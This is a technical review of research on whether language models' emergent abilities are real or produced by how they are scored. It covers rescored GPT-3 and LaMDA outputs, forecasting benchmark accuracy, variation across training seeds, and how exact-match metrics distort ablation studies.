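BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs, which made a direct test possible. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored the same outputs by Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is the closest parallel to the GPT-3 experiment, but it is small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and add that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original score either.

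Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, small networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Their average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers instead counted the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. In two other experiments, networks that classified handwritten digits or characters improved gradually on single images, but appeared to jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a harsh score is enough to create a jump. They don't show that scoring caused the jumps reported in language models, for which the evidence is the re-scored GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs.

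The paper's conclusions became more cautious between versions. The May 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The NeurIPS version later that year called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that other abilities may really appear abruptly. Schaeffer was bolder in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news item from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, which quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

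### The replies, and what re-scoring leaves open

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that exact match is what people ultimately want on many tasks. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would do little to measure whether the model can add.

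This is a good reason to report exact match, but it doesn't show what causes the jump. A user may care only about complete answers even when the model's per-token accuracy improves gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept part of the point. They list as limitations that the best score depends on human preferences and that they know of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds.

The post's second argument is harder to answer. Wei concedes that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if it let people predict the score they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Re-scoring old outputs can't supply that evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly predicted how a change of score would alter the curves, but they already had the outputs of the largest GPT-3 and did not predict its accuracy from the three smaller models.

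Even an accurate forecast of the smooth score may leave a wide range for exact match. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will have a per-token accuracy of 97% on 20-token answers, and the true figure is 99%. If errors are independent, the developer will have predicted an exact-match score of 54% when the true score is 82%. Exact match magnifies a small forecast error for the same reason that it turns a small improvement into a jump.

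A smooth curve also doesn't prove that nothing abrupt happened inside the model. Suppose a model adds five-digit numbers correctly except that it never carries into one particular column, and that half of the test sums need that carry. It gets 90% of digits and 50% of sums right. Suppose a slightly larger model gets every digit right. The 10-point rise in per-digit accuracy could easily pass for one more step in a gradual trend, even though the larger model has learned a rule that the smaller one lacks. Re-scoring establishes only that when two scores give different curves for identical outputs, the difference between the curves comes from the scores.

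Wei also argues that smooth improvement on some tasks doesn't imply smooth improvement on all. His main example is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where LaMDA's cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Partial-credit scores on this and other tasks also rise sharply at the same model size.

The weaker half of this evidence comes from partial-credit scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both and found that they too can fall sharply when the per-token error rate rises slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. BLEU normally multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words before taking a root, so a text with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. This objection doesn't apply to the kink in the loss, because the loss gives graded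 credit for every token. Later work found more jumps under continuous scores, in some cases by training the same model many times.

In the post, Wei also answers the complaint about sparse sampling. He grants that a model with 1,000,001 parameters is unlikely to be much better than one with 1,000,000, so the curve would probably look continuous with enough models. But if the score stays flat over a long range before it rises, extrapolating from the flat part still fails to predict the rise. He also points to cases where performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply, and he doubts that any other metric would make them look smooth or predictable. No order-preserving rescaling of the same score can remove such a dip. A score that uses other information, such as the probabilities behind the answers, could in principle improve throughout, so each case has to be checked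 separately.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

In 2023, the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, so multiple choice seemed like an easy case for the mirage argument. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, with six new coauthors, found that a smoother score doesn't necessarily make a result predictable. Their paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), traced how evaluation software turns a model's probabilities into an accuracy figure, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

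The calculation starts with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could write. The software converts this to an ordinary probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the options in the question to get the right answer's share. It uses the options' shares to compute either the Brier score or the accuracy, which is 1 if the right option has the largest share.

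For every question, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues calculated how strongly the score at each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 for the log-probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did once the right answer's probability was divided by the total for all options. Switching from these shares to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The measures ranked in nearly the same order on the other benchmarks and model families, with 82% to 90% of the combinations they checked following it strictly, depending on the type of correlation.

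The greatest loss on ARC Challenge therefore came from the division, before any all-or-nothing rule applied. This happens because the division makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other three, each gets 0.2 and the answer counts as correct. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them, the answer counts as wrong, even though the right option still has a probability of 0.4.

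A larger model can score lower on a multiple-choice question even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong option 0.01. A larger model, which puts more probability on answers of this kind, gives them 0.10 and 0.12. The probability of the right option has risen fivefold, but its share of the two options' total has fallen from 67% to 45%, so accuracy has dropped from 1 to 0. In the data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together with compute. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

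Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either is close to becoming more probable than the right one, so gains on some questions don't reliably cancel losses on others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest modelling each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether this would allow accurate forecasts.

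In 2022, Wei and colleagues saw a sign of this on three multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as the models grew, and diverged only at the size where accuracy started to rise. In such cases the probability of the right answer alone does little to predict the jump, and it is more useful to measure how far it exceeds the probabilities of the wrong answers.

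These findings weaken the 2023 paper's recommendation of continuous scores as probably better for forecasting. The Brier score has no threshold, but it still depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options, so a curve without a jump can still be hard to extrapolate.

### Forecasting benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to make the forecasts Wei asked for. By the end of 2025 they had succeeded in some settings, mostly on tasks where small models already do better than chance.

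*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data on how benchmark performance relates to training loss. After a suitable transformation, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

A team at Apple got much better results under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, on a fixed mixture of data. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they described accuracy Q as a function of training compute C by

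−log Q = A / C^a

where A and a are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems graded by exact match on the final answer.

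The formula has the same form as the one in the mirage argument, where the negative logarithm of exact match is L·(N/c)^α. This is also a power law, with model size in place of compute and the answer length absorbed into the constant. An S-shaped accuracy curve can therefore be predictable. But compounding errors can't be the full reason for the fit, since half of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and Krajewski and colleagues say they have no explanation for why the formula works.

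They also compared this direct method with the two-stage approach that Wei had outlined, which first predicts a smooth quantity and then converts it to accuracy. Log-probability, loss and Brier score all tracked average accuracy closely when the data included the larger models. But the two-stage approach produced worse forecasts, with average errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points against 1.5 for the direct method. The team attributes this to the second stage amplifying errors from the first.

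Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, and they report that extrapolation is reliable only beyond a threshold of compute that differs between tasks. This matters for the original dispute because, when every small model seems to lack an ability, their method has no scores to fit and cannot predict when improvement will begin. It can only predict how far scores will rise after they have started to improve.

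Other methods try to measure ability below that threshold. PassUntil, a score described by Berti and colleagues, estimates very small success rates by sampling a large number of answers from a model. It can measure success rates that would otherwise appear to be zero, much as the larger test sets did for GPT-3, but its developers tested it only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. Snell and others fine-tune small models on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and use the shift to estimate when larger models will show it without such training. Their predictions extend only to about four times the scale of the models they have.

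Forecasts have also moved away from fixed formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. According to the paper, averaging the token losses into one number discards useful information, and no single family of curves fits every task, because accuracy rises on some and levels off or falls on others.

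Two papers describe a similar split in their summaries of earlier work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls forecasts of task performance much noisier than forecasts of loss, but notes that accuracy often follows simple power laws under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that choosing the metric carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity. It also cites evidence that training loss corresponds closely to capability when the training data stay the same, even if model size or architecture changes.

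The condition about data matters. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Elhady and others (2025), who continued training Llama 2 7B to teach it Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version was trained only on text in the new language, and another on a mixture with 20% English. The two reached almost the same loss on new text in the target language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version without it never improved as sharply.

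## Repeated training runs: jumps that survive a continuous score

A graph of ability against model size usually shows one trained model at each size. But a number called the random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees its data, so a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Re-scoring old outputs can't show how much of a jump comes from this variation. Measuring that requires training the same model many times with different seeds.

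### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained small models on two tasks, with 250 models per size for counting and 200 per size for addition. In the counting task, the model gets two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes the digits of a sum in reverse order, with index marks that show which digits belong together. Training examples had lengths of up to 30 for counting and 35 for addition, while the tests used lengths of 60 and 40. A model could therefore pass only if it had learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it had seen.

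At many model sizes, addition runs that differed only in their seed fell into two groups, one with high exact-match scores and one with low scores. Larger models mostly had a better chance of landing in the high group. The table shows how this can look like a sudden jump, assuming that a successful run scores 90%, a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points from each model size to the next.

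| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model per size sees only scores of 5% and 90%. In 57% of such series, the score jumps once and stays high. In another 41%, it falls back at least once. The average across runs rises by a steady 17 points per step, but the researcher can't see that from one run per size.

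On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, while the average score, the share of runs above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. On counting, the average score fell and then rose as models got wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, but the chance of success fell before it rose. Jason Wei had doubted that any metric could smooth out dips of this kind, but the change in how often training runs succeeded explains this one without a change of metric.

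Zhao and colleagues also show individual curves for the seeds whose counting performance improved most abruptly and most linearly. These curves are weaker evidence than the grouping, because the same seed gives unrelated starting parameters at different model sizes. Each curve is in effect a series of random draws, and among 250 such series a few will look extreme.

One change was abrupt even across the whole population of runs. High-scoring addition runs appeared once models had three layers (successive stages of computation) or two attention heads per layer (components that carry information between tokens). One-layer models of every width failed at the longer counts, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training. So learning the procedure does seem to require a minimum size, but that size is smaller than the one at which most single runs would show a jump.

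### The worst token in a sequence

Exact match could have created the two groups by itself. Suppose the per-token error rates of many runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%. If errors are independent and answers have 40 tokens, 31% of the runs will score below 10% on exact match, 36% will score above 90%, and only 33% will score in between.

To check for this, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on each correct token under teacher forcing and kept only the largest loss in each sequence:

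error = average over test sequences of max(−log p₁, …, −log p_L)

A score based on the largest token loss in a sequence is a continuous counterpart of exact match, because both depend on the worst-predicted token. If the largest loss is below 0.69 (ln 2), every correct token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding gets the whole sequence right. But the score has no cutoff, so a slight change in the probabilities changes it only slightly.

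The addition runs still formed two groups under the continuous score. The evidence is less clear for counting, because the failed runs' losses were more spread out. Even in the setting with the strongest split, where about a quarter of runs failed, the failures formed only a wide bump in the tail of the distribution.

The worst token dominates the score. Suppose one run has a loss of 0.01 on all 40 tokens of an answer, and another has the same losses except for a single token with a loss of 5. Their worst-token losses differ by 4.99, but their average losses differ by only 0.12. Zhao and colleagues chose the maximum because errors are rare and an average would obscure them. The maximum is a reasonable way to test whether a run learned the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how much the runs differ in their typical per-token loss, which matters more for the mirage argument.

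A continuous score doesn't guarantee that the groups are real either, because the number of peaks in a distribution depends on the scale. An order-preserving rescaling can create or remove a dip between two peaks, as exact match did in the example above. Such a rescaling can't put runs into an empty gap, so a nearly empty gap is better evidence of real groups than a shallow dip.

### Qwen2.5 models with a new top layer

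Zhao and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that largely avoids the worst-token problem because each answer is a single letter. Training large models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. The main experiments used 80 random seeds per setting.

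| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | All runs around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All runs around or above 25% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the runs near 0% were failing to give a valid answer rather than choosing wrong letters. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether the model relearned the answer format, and less in how much it knows.

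The split also appeared in the negative log-likelihood, which is the log-probability of the correct answer with the sign reversed. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions, Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test to check whether the distribution had more than one peak. The p-value was below 0.001, which is strong evidence against a single peak. At 5%, the continuous score separated groups of runs whose accuracies were all near zero. By contrast, the language-modelling loss had a single, nearly symmetric peak across the 80 seeds, so the split isn't a general feature of training noise.

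In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shortcut, which moves the first one. The two rules produce different questions for test sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". When 90% of the statements the models practised copying were of a kind that favours the correct rule, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. The log-likelihoods of these runs also had more than one peak.

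None of these experiments trained a large model in the ordinary way. The counting, addition and grammar tests are designed to go beyond the training examples, where runs are known to vary more, and the Qwen runs share almost all of their pretrained parameters and differ in how they recover from damage. Evidence from ordinary pretraining suggests a smaller role for chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes work by van der Wal and others, who found that abilities generally appear at similar stages whatever the seed, although some runs differ substantially. Chang and others tracked the loss on individual tokens in a million tokens of held-out text across five pretraining runs and found sudden changes that recurred at consistent points. Neither an all-or-nothing score nor an unlucky seed easily explains those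 changes.

### A loss threshold in models of up to 32 billion parameters

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained larger models in the ordinary way, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested saved copies from throughout training on twelve benchmarks and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. The three models followed nearly the same curve on each benchmark.

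On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to rise. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

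For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The turning point remained under both, although the Brier score was already improving before the threshold. That score can improve without any gain in the ability to answer the questions. Summed over four options, it is 1.5 for a model that always puts all its probability on A and 0.75 for one that gives each option 25%. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and by that standard progress began at the threshold.

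They apply the same argument to the LaMDA results, where switching to the Brier score had made the jumps disappear. If those scores were averages over the options, as they suspect, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on these tasks. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly by spreading their probabilities more sensibly, without getting better at finding the answer. This depends on a guess about how the scores were calculated, but it shows why a smooth curve may not reflect growing ability.

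The choice of continuous score matters here. Xia and others found that the probability of the correct option improves smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues, who use a different continuous score, reply that this one ignores the wrong options, whose probabilities can also rise.

Du and colleagues also found more of a bend than a jump. After the threshold, MMLU accuracy climbed gradually as the loss fell. Their result supports the claim that extrapolation from weaker models can fail, but gives little support to the claim that abilities appear all at once. Only three training runs crossed the threshold, and its value of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer. They scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the turning point there could be a floor effect.

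Learning the answer format might explain the bend on MMLU, as it seems to explain the two groups of Qwen runs. But the models that showed the bend on MMLU improved from the beginning on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a similar multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is simply harder.

### When a model starts to learn biographies

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, produced sharper changes and proposed an explanation. They mixed invented biographies, each containing five facts such as birth city and employer, into ordinary web text. On this mixture they trained models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the architecture of Pythia, a family of open research models. With the share of biographies fixed, small models memorized almost none of the biographical facts, but above a certain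 model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up more of the data.

Changing the share while keeping the model at 70 million parameters gave a similar threshold. The table gives averages over three seeds. The answers were graded by exact match, so the last column adds the per-token equivalent, assuming a typical answer has three tokens.

| Share of biographies in the data | Exact match | Per-token equivalent, three tokens |
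|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 30% | 7.3% | 42% |
| 35% | 27.5% | 65% |
| 40% | 40.4% | 74% |
| 45% | 58.1% | 83% |

The assumed length changes where the rise is steepest, but the flat stretch and the upward turn remain. Random guessing would also achieve an exact-match score of 0.4%, so the flat stretch doesn't hide slow progress that longer answers have reduced to near zero. Gu and colleagues report that the transition appears in validation loss too. The standard deviation across seeds was about 3 points at most, so in three runs, at least, these models didn't split into successes and failures, unlike those of Zhao and colleagues.

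Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. A small model gains more from learning common patterns in web text than from learning any biography. A larger model has room for more of these patterns, and at some size the next one would reduce the loss less than a fact about an invented person. The invented facts all reduce the loss by about the same amount, so many of them become worth learning at about the same model size.

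Experiments that removed some of the people, so that each remaining fact appeared more often, support this account. With biographies making up 20% of the data, a 410-million-parameter model scored 0.4% when the data covered 1.28 million people, 1.2% with 800,000 and 39.8% with 720,000. More training didn't get a 70-million-parameter model past the threshold at the same 20% share, and it stayed near zero even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

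Gu and colleagues also show that the threshold share follows a power law in model size, so a jump can be real and still predictable. The 2022 definition of emergence combined jumps with unpredictability, which this experiment separates.

However, the invented facts are unusually uniform. Facts in real text appear at very different frequencies, so they would probably become worth learning at different model sizes, and a test that averages over them could improve smoothly. The high cost also prevented Gu and colleagues from repeating every experiment with several seeds, and their two largest models were trained on only one to two billion tokens.

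### Breaks within a single training run

An average can hide sudden changes in the same way when a single model learns different skills at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes by tracking the loss on each example separately and dividing each change in loss among different directions in the model's parameter space. They then grouped examples whose losses fell at similar times.

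In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by the ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit. Splitting by direction also recovered carrying, a skill that the ordinary curves didn't reveal. The method produced interpretable groups in an English language model as well. It has a weakness as evidence of abruptness, because it dates each breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The match between the groups and recognisable skills is more persuasive than the dates.

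Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied a jump that appears even when scores are averaged over tokens. Their main model, which had one layer and one attention head, read 16 numbers, copied the first, and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped rapidly, and the share of correct output tokens rose just as fast. Both scores count every token equally, so the jump can't come from scoring a sequence by its worst token.

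During the plateau, the model already got the first output right, since this only required copying, and it was gradually learning which inputs to attend to. The share of attention on the relevant numbers rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run, partly while the loss was barely moving. The plateau became shorter when Gopalani and Hu artificially strengthened attention to those numbers and longer when they weakened it. So a gradual internal change led to a sudden change in a continuous score.

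The experiment used a toy model, and only partial evidence links its behavior to that of large models. During the plateau, the toy model tended to repeat tokens, and its internal states at different positions became nearly identical. Gopalani and Hu found both patterns early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, but this doesn't establish that those models made the same kind of jump.

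Barez and colleagues describe a more direct case, which Olsson and others studied in language models in 2022. Olsson's group subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th to measure how much a model benefits from a longer context. This difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as the models formed induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a sequence and predict the token that followed it. The total loss showed only a small bump.

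Other reports of transitions are less certain. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They saw a transition in the counts of correct and incorrect words, but none in the loss. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the transition could easily be the effect of all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

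### Whether a curve can settle the question

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that both sides use the wrong criterion for emergence. In physics and biology, they write, a property is emergent when a system has organised itself so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. For example, fluid dynamics uses quantities such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without tracking individual molecules. This definition does not require a sudden change.

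Krakauer and colleagues also wouldn't call a sudden jump in performance emergence on its own, since a computer program can go from failing completely to working perfectly when the programmer adds its last loop. For language models, they ask for evidence of an internal mechanism that compresses what the model has learned and explains the ability without reference to individual parameters. Their possible example is a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to build an internal picture of the board without any increase in scale. They are cautious even about this example, because another study described the picture as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model used it to choose moves was weak.

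Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in their survey and say that researchers haven't yet applied it to most of the 137 abilities that Wei lists as emergent. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that arguments about metrics miss the nature of emergence, but concludes instead that neural networks' abilities are genuinely emergent because they arise from the joint behaviour of many simple, nonlinear parts.

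Much of this disagreement is about what the word "emergent" means. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous needs a forecast either way. But asking for a mechanism is useful for judging scores, because evidence of a mechanism doesn't depend on the grading method. Gopalani and Hu's attention experiment comes closest to showing one, in a one-layer model.

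### What is left of the 2023 argument

The arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues and their re-scored GPT-3 answers still hold. None of the later experiments repeats those tests and gets a different result. But the preprint also made a stronger claim, that the choice of metric was probably the whole explanation. That claim fails, and the published version dropped it. The log-likelihoods of the Qwen runs, the validation loss of Gu and colleagues and the plateau in the one-layer model all show abrupt changes or separate groups under scores that are not all-or-nothing.

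Schaeffer and colleagues warned that too few large models could make a smooth curve appear to jump. Zhao and colleagues later strengthened this argument by showing that too few training runs per size can have the same effect. In the example with success rates of 30% and 70%, two models of different sizes, each trained once, could easily differ by 85 points, although the averages for their sizes differ by 34.

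The jumps that survive a continuous score are mostly small or artificial cases, and the exceptions are limited. The largest models, those of Du and colleagues, start improving late and then climb gradually. Nobody in this literature has trained a frontier-sized model enough times to see whether its abilities split into successes and failures across runs. A jump in exact match alone is therefore weak evidence of an equally large change in the model, but the mirage argument doesn't justify dismissing the jump until somebody has checked a continuous score and, where the budget allows, a second seed.

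## Ablation and patching experiments: how the score changes which components look important

Researchers often define the importance of a model's component as the drop in score when they remove it. A score that exaggerates a small change in the output therefore exaggerates the component's importance too, and a component looks irrelevant if removing it leaves the score unchanged. The score can also determine which components a researcher examines. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) describes an automated method that deletes a connection if patching it changes the task score by less than a set threshold. The remaining connections form a circuit, a part of the model that should be able to do the task without the rest.

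### Removing two heads from a sorting model

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, trained small transformers to sort or reverse lists of numbers between 1 and 99. The training lists had three to seven numbers and the test lists had eight to eleven, so the models had to apply what they had learned to longer lists. Ye ablated each component by replacing its output with its average over the test lists, and defined

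importance = exact match of the intact model − exact match of the ablated model

Ye compared this with the size of the component's gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in its weights. To shrink a network, people often keep the components with large gradients and remove the others. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with an average correlation of 0.73 over ten seeds, but the correlation for sorting was only 0.32. Ye then removed two heads whose gradients understated their importance and, separately, two whose gradients overstated it.

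The table gives the results on longer lists for one model per task. The last two columns are an illustration, because Ye doesn't report per-token accuracy. They assume lists of nine numbers, one token per number, and equal, independent errors.

| Task and heads removed | Exact match before | Exact match after | Per-token equivalent before | Per-token equivalent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, undervalued heads | 65.0% | 33.0% | 95% | 88% |
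| Sorting, overvalued heads | 65.0% | 68.5% | 95% | 96% |
| Reversal, undervalued heads | 35.5% | 0.5% | 89% | 56% |
| Reversal, overvalued heads | 35.5% | 8.5% | 89% | 76% |

Without the undervalued heads, the sorting model gets half as many lists right, but under these assumptions it still puts the right number in nearly nine positions out of ten. The heads do matter, since the per-token error rate rises from 4.7% to 11.6%, but a reader who sees only the 32-point drop in correct lists might think the model had lost most of its ability to sort.

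The reversal model lost about as many points of exact match, 35, but its per-token equivalent fell by 34 points instead of 7. Two ablations that lower exact match equally may therefore differ greatly in their effect on single tokens. The reversal figures are less certain because another of Ye's tables lists the same model at 45% for length nine, not 35.5%. The test may also have been small. All the scores in the table above are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 lists per test. If so, the 0.5% score after ablation represents one correct list, and the per-token equivalent could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 67%.

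The independence assumption is doubtful for sorting, because a model that writes the right numbers in the wrong order must get at least two positions wrong. Without any assumption about how errors are distributed, the exact-match scores only limit per-token accuracy to between 65% and 96% before the ablation and between 33% and 93% after it. The upper limits apply if every wrong list contains only one mistake, and the lower limits if every wrong list is wrong at every position.

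For each seed, Ye chose a test length at which the intact model scored between 20% and 75%. This sensibly avoids the floor and ceiling, but exact match magnifies differences in per-token accuracy in that range. With nine tokens and independent errors, a one-point change in per-token accuracy changes exact match by between two and seven points.

The magnification doesn't undermine Ye's main comparison, because it depends only on how components rank within one model at one length. Converting every exact-match score to its per-token equivalent leaves that ranking unchanged, so the correlation with the gradients stays the same.

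Measured per-token accuracy could still give a different ranking, which no formula can recover from the exact-match scores. Suppose a model sorts nine numbers perfectly. Removing one head makes the last number wrong in half of the lists, while removing another makes every number wrong in a fifth of them. Exact match falls by 50 points without the first head and 20 without the second, but per-token accuracy falls by about 6 points without the first and 20 without the second, so the two metrics disagree about which head is more important.

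A separate weakness is that Ye shows the damage from removing undervalued heads for only one seed per task. The sorting seed has the lowest correlation of all ten, and Ye does not compare the damage with that from removing randomly chosen pairs of heads.

### Effects that exact match misses

In other ablation experiments, exact match makes effects look too small. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, on two simple tasks. In the copying task, the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, then must supply the fourth. In the addition task, it adds two numbers between 1 and 20.

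On 200 questions per task, exact match was 99.5% for copying and 0.0% for addition, so the addition score cannot fall any further. Copying answers are one token long, so errors cannot compound across tokens, but the score still does not change if the model becomes less confident in the right word and continues to rank it first.

Log-probability could still change in both cases. It averaged −0.83 for copying, a typical probability of 44% for the right word, and −7.44 for addition, or about 0.06%. Huang used half of the copying questions to find the five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability most. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered it by 0.41 on average. A drop of that size takes a probability from 44% to 29%, which may still be higher than that of any other word.

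Huang also asked whether these heads mattered only for copying or more generally. Removing them hurt copying by 0.139 more than it hurt addition, which means it also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27. Exact match would have hidden the effect on addition, because that score was already zero and no ablation could have lowered it. Any head that affected copying would therefore have looked specific to copying.

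Huang compared the difference of 0.139 with the same difference for 1,000 random sets of five heads. About 8% of the sets matched or exceeded it. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 questions per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 and 27% of random sets did at least as well. The claim that the heads were specific to copying therefore failed for GPT-2 small. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference was 0.492 and no random set matched it.

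A faulty intervention can give misleading results even when the score is graded. Huang first audited existing code meant to switch off one head at a time. The code acted after the model had mixed the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so it removed a slice of the mixture instead. Effects were measured by log-probability in both the faulty and corrected versions, but their correlation was only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

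### Matched controls

Removing any part of a network may do some damage, so an ablation needs a comparison that disturbs the network in a similar way. On copying, Huang's five heads had an average effect of 0.412, well above the range of −0.033 to 0.113 that contained 90% of the averages for random sets of heads. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where removing any head may be damaging, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five. None of these sets had as large an effect.

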